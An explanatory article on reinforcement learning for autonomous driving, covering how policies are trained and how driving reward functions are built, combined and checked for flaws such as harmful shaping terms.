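# Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous driving: reward functions, critical decisions and explanations

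## How reinforcement learning produces a driving policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated with a formula that a person writes. In autonomous driving, the agent controls a car, usually a simulated one, and the formula might add points for progress along the route and subtract them for collisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Because the agent learns this rule instead of a programmer writing it, its safety depends heavily on the reward formula and the situations the agent encountered in training.

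### A car approaches a crossing

A car is two seconds from a pedestrian crossing, and someone is standing at the kerb. The state is the full description of this scene, including the car's speed, the positions of the car and the pedestrian, and the colour of any traffic light. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state from the observation, which is the part of the state that reaches the agent. A pedestrian behind a parked van is part of the state but may be missing from the observation.

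An action is one of the options open to the agent. Suppose this car makes one decision per second and can either brake or hold its speed. Real agents decide more often and have more options. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) trained an agent that picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds, based on seven features such as speed, offset from the lane centre and the gap to an object. A policy can specify a single action for each state or give each action a probability. The half-trained policy in this example brakes 80% of the time and holds speed 20% of the time.

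The reward in this example has two terms, though real driving rewards have many. The car receives +10 for reaching the far side of the crossing, −100 for hitting the pedestrian, and 0 in all other seconds.

One attempt at the task is called an episode. In *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), an episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit an obstacle or ran out of time. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 studies and found other endings, including leaving the lane, breaking a traffic rule and standing still for too long. The choice of endings affects the value calculation. The agent can earn no reward after a terminal state, so that state's value is zero (*RL Basics*, Stanford-hosted notes). An agent that crashes therefore receives the penalty and also loses the reward it would have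 earned on the rest of the route. But when an episode merely runs out of steps, Irfan and colleagues still count the value of driving on, because the car could have continued.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and one decision per second, a reward one second away counts for 90% of its value, and one two seconds away for 81%. The agent's effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions. Irfan and colleagues used γ = 0.98, which gives a horizon of about 50 decisions, or ten seconds of driving in their setup. For that agent, a collision thirty seconds away would count for less than 5% of its penalty.

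To keep the calculations short, we compare the two actions at the crossing assuming that nothing the car does after this first decision changes the outcome.

If the car brakes, it slows during the first second, waits for the pedestrian to decide during the next, and drives through in the third. The return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it holds speed, it reaches the crossing one second sooner and can no longer stop. The pedestrian waits nine times in ten, giving a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and steps out one time in ten, giving a return of 0.9 × (−100) = −90. The average return is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−90) = −0.9.

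These averages are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the policy also chooses the action in state s. Here it is 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 6.3. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

| Action | Probability under the policy | Action value Q | Advantage Q − V |
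|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 8.1 | +1.8 |
| Hold speed | 0.2 | −0.9 | −7.2 |

Braking is only a little better than what the policy already does on average, because the policy mostly brakes. Holding speed is much worse.

### How the policy improves

The agent has to estimate the value of each action from its own drives, because it isn't told that pedestrians step out one time in ten. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that look inferior. A common method is to usually choose the action that looks best and otherwise choose one at random.

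Q-learning stores the estimates in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it moves one entry part of the way toward what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α is the step size. Suppose the car has held its speed and is one second from the crossing. After a run of uneventful passes, the entry for holding speed is 10. This time the pedestrian steps out. The collision ends the episode, so no future value enters the sum, and with α = 0.1 the entry falls to 10 + 0.1 × (−100 − 10) = −1. On later drives, the entry for holding speed one second earlier moves toward 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The collision penalty thus spreads backward through the table to the moment when braking could still have prevented the collision. The finished policy takes the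 action with the highest entry in each state. In Irfan and colleagues' agent, the step size for an entry shrinks each time that entry is updated. The first update replaces the entry, and the hundredth moves it about 6% of the way to the new estimate.

A table works when the number of states is modest, but a camera can produce more different images than any table could hold. Most driving agents therefore use a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable weights. The deep Q-network (DQN) keeps Q-learning but uses a network to estimate the values. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Delavari and colleagues found dominant in driving research, adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

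PPO works in rounds. Several copies of the agent drive for a fixed number of steps under the current policy. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each action they took, then changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It trains on the same batch of driving several times, which reduces the data needed but can change the policy too much based on too little data. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin, often 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. At the crossing, if braking starts with a probability of 0.8, raising it above 0.96 brings no further improvement.

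Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the 20% margin and −0.39 without any limit. The second average was negative because of one task on which training left the robot worse than random. The limit makes training more stable, but it doesn't affect whether the reward function rewards the right behavior.

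### Imitation learning, and the case for simulation

Imitation learning trains a driving policy without a reward. A person drives, a computer records the observations and the driver's actions, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used recordings of a person driving a simulated car with a physical steering wheel and pedals. The driver stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid cars and pedestrians, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a network that copied the recordings perfectly would also ignore them.

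Copying also lets small errors compound until the car is in a situation outside its training data, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. More careful recordings alone do not fix this. A careful driver starts to brake well before a crossing, so the recordings may contain no car that is ten metres away and still going fast. If the network brakes slightly late, it ends up in that situation with no example of what to do next. Dosovitskiy and colleagues injected noise while collecting their human driving data to make the learned policy more robust.

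A reinforcement learning agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. But it has to make those mistakes, and someone has to write a reward function. Many projects use both reinforcement learning and learning from demonstrations. Irfan and colleagues, for instance, combined their agent's own driving with demonstrations from a rule-based teacher.

The mistakes are one reason why training happens mostly in simulation and only rarely on real vehicles. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, cite public safety as the obstacle to training and testing policies on real roads at scale, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that some scenes, such as a child running in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage. The other reason is that reinforcement learning needs much more driving than imitation learning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained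 their imitation learner on about 14 hours of human driving. They trained their reinforcement learner for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving, and called this limited because hundreds of millions of steps are common.

Four simulators matter for what follows:

- CARLA is an open-source model of city streets, built on a video-game engine, with rendered camera images, weather, traffic and pedestrians.
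- nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator that lets a planner take over from the recorded driver.
- Waymax, which Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, introduced, starts from real scenes recorded by the company Waymo and runs on the same fast processors that train neural networks.
- MetaDrive assembles an unlimited supply of road maps from standard blocks, can import recorded traffic, and gives up photorealism for speed.

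Recorded traffic makes a scene realistic at the start, but the other road users may not respond to what the car then does. In nuPlan, simulated vehicles can follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, but pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, so the pedestrian at the crossing would walk out at the same moment whether or not the car braked. The risk with programmed traffic is that the policy exploits habits that real drivers may not share. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated road users in this way.

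Many agents in this literature never process camera images. Waymax does not simulate cameras. Its state consists of the position, heading, velocity and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, plus the road layout and traffic lights. CARLA can render images, but it also provides the exact location of every moving object, and many researchers use that instead. Delavari and colleagues describe inputs of four to six numbers for simple steering or speed control, and more than twenty when other vehicles are included. Other agents receive a map of the scene drawn from above.

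Exact positions reduce the computation needed for training and make explanations easier to phrase, since "the gap to the pedestrian" is already one of the inputs. But an agent that always stops at the crossing when given the pedestrian's exact position has shown only that it makes the right decision with that information. Most of the experiments in the later sections do not test whether a car could detect the pedestrian in rain or at dusk.

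### Why a policy needs explaining

A conventional self-driving system is a chain of modules for perception, planning and control. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the perception module missed the pedestrian or the planner chose badly. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) contrasts this with end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into control commands, with no intermediate steps to inspect. An agent that receives exact positions doesn't need to detect objects from sensor data, but a network still makes its decisions. Even the small network that Schulman and colleagues used for their robot tasks, with two layers of 64 units, has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and none is labelled with a rule such as "yield to pedestrians".

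Reading the training code is not enough to tell what a driving policy has learned. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, the known safety problems of machine learning in cars include separate training runs that can give different results on the same data, and training that may not cover every safety-critical situation. A good test record helps, but it does not show whether the car stopped because of the pedestrian or because of something that happened to accompany pedestrians in the test scenes, such as a painted crossing.

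A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the car slows down whenever a pedestrian is within 15 metres of its path. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the car braked at a particular moment. A question about a single decision is usually more precise when it names an alternative. Irfan and colleagues ask why the agent took one action (the fact) rather than another (the foil). "Why brake rather than hold speed?" and "Why brake rather than steer around?" concern the same decision but can have different answers.

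Global and local explanations cannot replace each other. A developer deciding whether to release a policy needs a global explanation, because a correct account of one stop gives little assurance about the next crossing. Someone investigating a crash needs a local explanation first, since a global rule that holds in 99% of cases may fail in the one that ended in a collision.

A table of action values is easier to inspect than a network, because anyone can look up the entries 8.1 and −0.9 and see why the car brakes. But a reader cannot tell from the entries which drives produced them or whether the reward was sensible.

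That leaves two questions, both of which the crossing illustrates. The first is whether the policy that earns the highest possible return under the reward function is also safe. Suppose the pedestrian steps out one time in 200 instead of one time in ten. Holding speed is then worth 0.995 × 9 + 0.005 × (−90), or about 8.5, against 8.1 for braking. An agent that learned these values perfectly would hold its speed and hit someone once in every 200 such approaches. Better training would not prevent this, because the reward function itself makes holding speed the higher-value choice.

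The second question is which decisions made a drive safe or unsafe. In the crossing example, the outcome depends on the choice the car makes in the first second, before anything has gone wrong. By the next second, when the impact comes, the car can no longer stop. This is easy to see with only two decisions, but an episode on the full route that Irfan and colleagues used can run to 600, and the decision that mattered may look much like the ones around it.

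## What driving reward functions contain and how their terms are combined

Published driving rewards usually have more terms than the two in the crossing example, because an agent that receives only a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing gets little guidance during the drive. The designer has to decide which aspects of the drive to measure and how to combine the measurements into the single number the agent maximises.

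### The families of terms

A dense term has a value at every step, such as the car's distance from the lane centre. A sparse term is zero until an event such as a collision occurs. Delavari and colleagues list which of the roughly 100 CARLA studies they cover use each term, so the counts below are close to percentages.

| Family | Term | When it applies | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance travelled toward the goal | Every step | 14 |
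| Progress | Bonus for reaching the goal | On the event | 26 |
| Speed | Closeness to a target speed | Every step | 59 |
| Lane position | Distance from the lane centre | Every step | 38 |
| Lane position | Heading relative to the lane | Every step | 31 |
| Comfort | Large or abrupt steering | Every step | 21 |
| Comfort | Jerk (rapid change in acceleration) | Every step | 4 |
| Rule compliance | Red lights, stop signs and similar | Every step in the review, though running a red light is an event | 7 |
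| Spacing | Distance to close obstacles | Every step | 3 |
| Spacing | Time to collision | Every step | 2 |
| Event penalty | Collision | On the event | 72 |

Collision penalties are common but spacing terms are rare, so most of these agents lose reward for crashing but not for getting dangerously close. They have to learn which approaches are dangerous by crashing repeatedly, which *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues rules out learning on real roads. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a reward based only on speed and collisions can lead an agent to drive erratically until it crashes, or to drive too cautiously.

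For highway driving, Shu and colleagues subtract c/t for each relevant nearby vehicle, where t is the time to collision and c is a constant, so halving the time to collision doubles the penalty. But if a car is two metres behind a truck and travelling at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite and this penalty is zero. Their reward covers that case with another penalty that grows as the distance shrinks.

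Few of the studies penalise traffic-rule violations. Without such a penalty, an agent has an incentive to stop at a red light only if running it tends to cause a collision or if another reward term accounts for the light.

The target speed is often such a term, and it can contain a good deal of driving knowledge. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) reconstructs the reward of an earlier planner, Think2Drive, in which the target is 80% of the speed limit on a clear road. Behind another vehicle, the target falls linearly from that value at 20.5 metres to zero at 8 metres. Under a 50 km/h limit, a car 14.25 metres behind another should therefore be doing 20 km/h. The agent gets useful feedback long before any collision, but it also learns to copy a simple braking rule. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, following this target exactly from 40 km/h would at first require braking at almost 10 m/s²,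 about the limit for tyres on a dry road.

Dense terms speed up learning by rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to lead to a good drive, but that expectation may be wrong. Unless they take the form called potential-based shaping, these terms can change which policy earns the most reward.

### What a crash costs when the episode ends

More than half of the CARLA studies also end the episode at a collision. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the drive, and this loss acts as a second penalty that is not in the reward formula. If an agent earns 1 per step for progress and the discount factor is 0.98, driving on indefinitely would return 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so a crash with a stated penalty of 100 lowers its return by 150.

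Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call this loss the hidden collision penalty. They train a one-tenth-scale racing car that hits a wall, recovers under a separate controller and carries on. For a collision on the k-th step from now and a recovery lasting m steps, the average loss is

hidden penalty = γ^(k+m) × V(state after recovery)

For their car, this is an error in the value estimate, because the car keeps driving after the crash. The faster the car recovers, the larger the error. On a public road, a serious crash does end the trip, so the forfeited reward rightly discourages the agent from crashing.

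The size of the future reward lost when a crash ends the episode is still arbitrary. The loss is small for a poor policy early in training, which expects little reward from the rest of the drive, and for a good policy that has almost arrived. Ending the episode can even benefit the agent. If an agent loses 1 per step while stuck in traffic with no end in sight, and its expected return from continuing is −50, then a crash with a penalty of 40 gives it a higher return.

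Jaeger and colleagues ran into a related problem in nuPlan, where training scenes last only 15 seconds. A car could finish its route before the scene ended and then had no more reward to lose. Their planners drove aggressively until the researchers added a constant bonus for surviving each step.

Discounting reduces both the stated and the hidden penalty more the further away the crash is. With a factor of 0.98 per 0.2-second step, a penalty of 100 ten seconds ahead counts for 100 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36, so an immediate gain of 40 would outweigh it. Two seconds ahead, the same penalty counts for about 82. Discounting therefore has little effect on emergency braking, but it matters for decisions with delayed consequences, such as which lane to take before a merge.

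How much weight an agent gives to future penalties depends on both the discount factor and the length of a time step. Jaeger and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 and train their CARLA agent at ten steps per second, so a penalty ten seconds away keeps 37% of its value, almost the same as in the earlier example with a factor of 0.98. Raising the factor toward 1 would give distant penalties more weight, but Honda and colleagues note that the values then contain a large common component, which can destabilise learning.

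### Weighted sums and products

The most familiar way to combine terms is to add them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general form:

r = w_safety × r_safety + w_progress × r_progress + w_comfort × r_comfort + w_rules × r_rules

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward function. It adds 1 for each metre the car travels along the lane, plus 0.1 times the car's speed divided by 80 km/h. It subtracts the car's offset from the lane centre divided by the lane width, and it subtracts 40 if the car collides or leaves the road.

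Jaeger and colleagues multiply instead:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each factor p is 1 while the car respects a constraint and lower when it does not:

- The lane factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 on the marking.
- The speeding factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it.
- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane gives a factor of 0.
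- If a one-second forecast at constant speed predicts a collision, the factor is 0.5. Uncomfortable driving can also reduce the reward by up to half.

Major infractions end the episode. In CARLA, these are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The final penalty T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the rest.

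This example compares the two formulas for a car that drives a 100-metre route at a constant 36 km/h (10 m/s) and receives one reward per second. It leaves the forecast and comfort factors out of the product.

| Second | What happens | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centred and within the limit | 10.045 | 10 |
| 2 | Drifts halfway to the lane marking | 9.795 | 5 |
| 3 | Exceeds a 32 km/h limit by 4 km/h | 10.045 | 5 |
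| 4 | Hits a stopped car after ten more metres | −29.955 | 9 |
| Total | | −0.07 | 29 |

A clean drive over the whole route would earn about 100 points under either formula, excluding any arrival bonus. Under the weighted sum, the drive that crashed earns about 100 points less: 60 for the undriven part of the route, 40 for the collision and 0.25 for the drift. Under the product, it earns 71 points less: 60 for the undriven part of the route, 10 for the drift and speeding, and only 1 for the collision.

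The best argument for the weighted sum is that each term gives feedback independently, so an agent that drives badly in most respects can still learn from improving in one. Its main weakness is that a high score on one term can offset a low score on another. If the car had crashed one second later, the extra ten metres would have raised its total reward to about +10, more than it would have received by staying parked. A much larger collision penalty would prevent this, but early in training, when most drives end in a crash, it could teach the agent not to drive at all.

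The weights also depend on how often the agent decides. The distance term adds up to the length of the route at any decision rate, whereas the lane penalty applies once per step. With ten decisions per second, the penalty for the one-second drift would total 2.5 instead of 0.25.

The argument for multiplying the terms is that the agent can then earn reward only by completing the route, which is worth at most 100 points. It cannot accumulate reward by waiting, for example. Huang and colleagues also multiply their terms, because a factor near zero brings the whole reward near zero, however good the rest of the driving is.

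The same property makes learning harder, since an agent that cannot yet keep its lane may earn almost nothing for anything else. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep a factor above zero if an agent early in training cannot avoid violating it, as with comfort. A second weakness is that a late crash reduces the reward very little. A collision in the last metre of the route removes at most 2 points out of 100, while in the weighted sum it still removes 40.

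The nuPlan benchmark's score multiplies several conditions, such as causing no collision, by a weighted average of route completion, time to collision, speed compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. Jaeger and colleagues also trained with a reward that adds these four terms in the same ratio, but they advise against using it generally. Under this reward, a parked car earns 11 of the 16 points because it scores perfectly on everything except route completion.

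### A separate limit on harm

A weighted sum requires the designer to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning asks instead how much harm is acceptable on average. It keeps reward and cost apart and looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, reward progress, subtract heading errors and lane offset, and add 10 for reaching the destination or subtract 5 for failing to. A collision or leaving the road adds 2 to the cost.

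A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d). After each round of training, λ changes according to how far the cost is from the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this update with PPO. The algorithm subtracts λ times an action's cost advantage from its reward advantage. If the limit is 0.2, the average cost is 2.2 and α is 0.5, λ rises by 1 in the next round. An overtaking manoeuvre with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1 has a combined advantage of 3 − λ, so training makes it more likely while λ is below 3 and less likely once λ is above 3. When the average cost drops below 0.2, λ falls.

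The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". This is attractive because the designer sets a limit that people can discuss, and training finds the weight needed to meet it. If each collision has a cost of 2, for example, a limit of 0.2 permits one collision in ten drives, which is obviously too lax.

The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it by driving very safely on empty roads and dangerously at one junction. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a remedy in which λ depends on the state, so the penalty can be high only at that junction.

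Training can also oscillate, because the multiplier λ keeps rising until the policy has changed enough, and by then it may be too high. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), safety violations made λ grow so fast that training became unstable, and the results depended on λ's starting value, although each method had only one training run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one correction, which reduces the overshoot by adding terms for the current size of the violation and its rate of change.

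### A strict order of priority

Enough progress can outweigh any finite weight on a violation, but a strict priority order prevents this. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts driving rules into ranked classes and compares two trajectories by the highest-ranked rule that each one breaks. If those rules have the same rank, the trajectory with the smaller maximum violation score is better. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with four rules in three classes, so two of the rules share a rank.

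If keeping clear of pedestrians ranks above staying in the lane, it is better for a car blocked by a delivery van to cross an empty oncoming lane than to squeeze past a pedestrian on the other side of the van. This holds no matter how much time squeezing past would save. The designer only has to rank the rules, and can later explain the car's choice by naming the rule that took precedence.

Almost any movement carries slightly more collision risk than standing still, so a car that gives absolute priority to avoiding collisions stays parked. Practical schemes for ranking goals therefore use thresholds. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a deep Q-network with four ranked goals (correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort), each with its own threshold. In schemes of this type, the agent discards actions that fall short of the top goal's threshold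 and uses the next goal to choose among the rest. This lets the car move, but the designer still has to set a number that determines how much risk to accept to make progress.

*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) builds a hierarchy of rules into an ordinary reward by giving each level a coefficient between 0 and 1. This works with standard algorithms and can handle situations where one rule overrides another, but it turns the priorities back into weights. If the top level has a coefficient of 1 and the next 0.1, eleven units of the lower level outweigh one of the higher.

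### Rewards from a barrier function

Distance and time to collision describe the car's current situation. A control barrier function makes it possible to score the action as well. The designer defines a function h that is positive inside a set of safe states, zero at its edge and negative outside. It could be the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a minimum gap. In the version for discrete steps that Shu and colleagues give, an action is acceptable if

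h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

with η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2 per second and 50 metres to spare, the car may use up 10 metres in the next second, then 8, then 6.4. It can approach the edge of the safe set, but only ever more slowly, and it never crosses it.

Engineers usually apply this condition as a filter that corrects unsafe actions while the car is driving. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, turn it into a reward for training. From a model of the car's motion they calculate ψ, which is negative when an action violates the condition, and then add

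−min(max(−ψ/ψ_th, 0), 1)

to the reward. This is zero for an acceptable action, falls in proportion to the violation and reaches −1 when the violation equals the threshold ψ_th.

The best argument for the method is that it distinguishes braking from accelerating when the car is in the same position. A penalty based on distance, or on time to collision assuming constant speed, is the same for both actions until their effects appear in later steps. The method also has only one safety setting to tune, while each of the rewards Xu and Alrifaee compared it with has two, and its results varied less across settings.

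However, a penalty loses the formal guarantee of a filter, because it only makes an unsafe action less attractive instead of preventing it. The penalty can also be small. Xu and Alrifaee average it over all other vehicles, then average the result with the penalties for the left and right road edges. With ten other vehicles, the worst possible violation toward one of them is penalized by 1/30, or about 0.03 per step, while driving along the path at full speed is rewarded with up to 0.1. Calculating the penalty also requires an accurate motion model and the states and actions of the other vehicles. The simulated cars communicate their states to each other, which human drivers do not do.

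### Rewards that language models write or score

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats reward design as a search for the reward function whose trained policy has the highest task success rate, which is measured separately from the reward. The method uses several vision-language models, which process images as well as text. One sets the objective for a stage of training, others analyse it and write the reward code, and another reviews the results before the next stage. Generating several candidate reward functions in parallel is meant to limit the damage from a faulty one.

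*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applies a similar method to a racing game. A language model writes many reward functions, and the system keeps those that agree best with preferences it has already collected. It trains an agent on each one, and a vision-language model compares the agents in pairs using video and driving data. A person then comments on the best agent, and the cycle repeats.

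Systems that search for reward functions automatically can try more formulas than an engineer would, and they produce code that an engineer can read. Their weak point is the fitness measure used to compare candidates, which has to capture what good driving is, just as a hand-written reward function does. If the measure counts only successful trips, a trip with a near miss scores the same as one with a comfortable pass. Each candidate that passes the first selection also needs its own training run.

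A vision-language model can instead score the driving directly. Huang and colleagues use CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a sentence. They measure how closely an overhead image matches a sentence describing a clear road, subtract its similarity to "Two cars have collided with each other on the road," and halve the result. They limit this score to between −0.1 and 0.2, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and use it to set the desired speed. A score of 0.02 becomes 0.4, so the car should drive at 40% of its maximum speed. The reward multiplies closeness to this speed by factors for lane position, heading and stability. When a detector finds a person, a two-wheeler or an animal in the camera image, a larger model describes the danger in words, and a closer match with that description lowers the score.

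Huang and colleagues argue that a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping off it may be equally far away, yet call for different responses. A model that recognises the difference can warn the agent before it hits anyone. But large models take 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer, while control cycles last 20 to 100 milliseconds, and they sometimes describe things that are not there. Huang and colleagues therefore use them only during training, which avoids the delay on the road, but the policy may still have learned from their errors. The detector can also fail to call the larger model, because its 11 object types, which include zebras and giraffes, do not include cargo that has fallen off a truck.

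### Rewards learned from human preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to give either one a score. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out how to learn a reward from such comparisons. Annotators see two drives, A and B, and choose the one that was more ethically appropriate. A network gives each step a reward, and the totals R(A) and R(B) predict the choice:

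P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two options have equal reward totals, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. If one leads by 2, its probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the annotators' choices, and the driving agent then maximises the learned reward.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) argues for this approach because predefined rewards often fail to capture the complexity of what people value and expect. For example, many people could tell whether a car had passed a cyclist considerately, but few could write a formula for doing so. Inverse reinforcement learning, which has a similar aim, infers the reward from recordings of expert drivers. It needs large amounts of good data, and Peng and colleagues note that the resulting rewards often generalise poorly.

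Learned preferences have a similar weakness. The reward model is trained only on driving that annotators saw, and an agent in training soon drives in ways that data doesn't cover. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes training on preferences alone as prone to instability and drift, and combines preferences with scores from driving rules.

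Comparisons between equally long clips also cannot determine whether a constant should be added to the reward of every step, because the constant changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. But it matters for safety, because it changes how much the agent loses by crashing. With a discount factor of 0.98, adding 1 per step raises the value of the rest of a long drive by about 50, and subtracting 1 lowers it by about 50, which may be enough to make an early end attractive. The designer therefore has to fix the constant separately or add an explicit penalty for collisions.

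## Checking a reward function by calculation

A designer can find some flaws in a reward function before training by calculating the return of a few imagined drives and comparing the results with what people would want. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into eight checks and tried them on published work. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and reconstructed the reward functions of ten in full, mostly by writing to the researchers. These reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, and the study first appeared in 2021.

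Five of the eight checks cover shaping, the ranking of drives, risk tolerance, loopholes and missing outcomes. A reward function that fails any of these has a flaw. Failing any of the other three, which cover duplicated outcomes, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions, is only a warning.

### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for habits

Knox and colleagues call a reward based on outcomes, such as arriving or colliding, the true reward. They call a reward for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the lane centre, a shaping reward. Following two standard textbooks, they advise designers to specify what the agent should achieve and leave open how it should behave.

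Of the 19 publications, 13 used shaping rewards, two arguably did and four did not. Some penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on, and one paid a bonus for overtaking. These terms can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes counts against a car that moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among ordinary drivers, keeping to the lane centre may correlate with safety because attentive drivers do both, but an agent that maximises centring need not drive safely. One surveyed paper, on a racing game, reports that its cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged.

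Real outcomes can also conflict. For example, a penalty for fuel use might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that a trade between two real outcomes can be worthwhile if the weights are right, since saved fuel has value in itself, while extra centring gained by reducing safety does not. Telling shaping apart from a reward for a real outcome still requires judgement. A reward for keeping right is shaping in some US states but reflects the law in others.

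### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it changed which policy was best. A method that avoids such a change has existed since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell published the work on policy invariance that Knox and colleagues cite. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states, and adds this shaping reward at every step:

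F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, a completed drive receives −Φ(s₀) in total. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

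The same cancellation works from any state in the middle of a drive. All action values in that state fall by Φ(s), so their order stays the same. At the crossing in the first section, braking was worth 8.1 and holding speed was worth −0.9. With a potential of 5, the values become 3.1 and −5.9, and braking is still worth 9 more.

Suppose a car swerves one metre out of its lane to avoid a cyclist, stays there for a step and returns. An ordinary penalty subtracts the offset, in metres, from the reward after each step. The potential-based version uses the potential Φ = −offset, and the discount factor is 0.9.

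| Step | Ordinary penalty, discounted | Potential-based reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Moves out by one metre | −1 | −0.9 |
| Stays out | −0.9 | +0.09 |
| Returns to the centre | 0 | +0.81 |
| Total | −1.9 | 0 |

The potential-based reward still gives the agent immediate feedback about drifting, but the swerve adds no net penalty. The ordinary penalty gives the agent a reason to pass closer to the cyclist.

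The potential's drop to zero at the end of the drive matters. Suppose the potential is the number of kilometres driven and there is no discounting. The car earns one point per kilometre, as it would with an ordinary progress reward, but the final drop to zero subtracts all those points. A car that crashes after five kilometres therefore loses its five points and still receives the collision penalty, whereas with an ordinary progress reward it would keep the five points.

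Potential-based shaping preserves only the best policy under the true reward. If that reward is flawed, the flaw remains. An agent that stops training early may also end up with a different policy than it would have without shaping.

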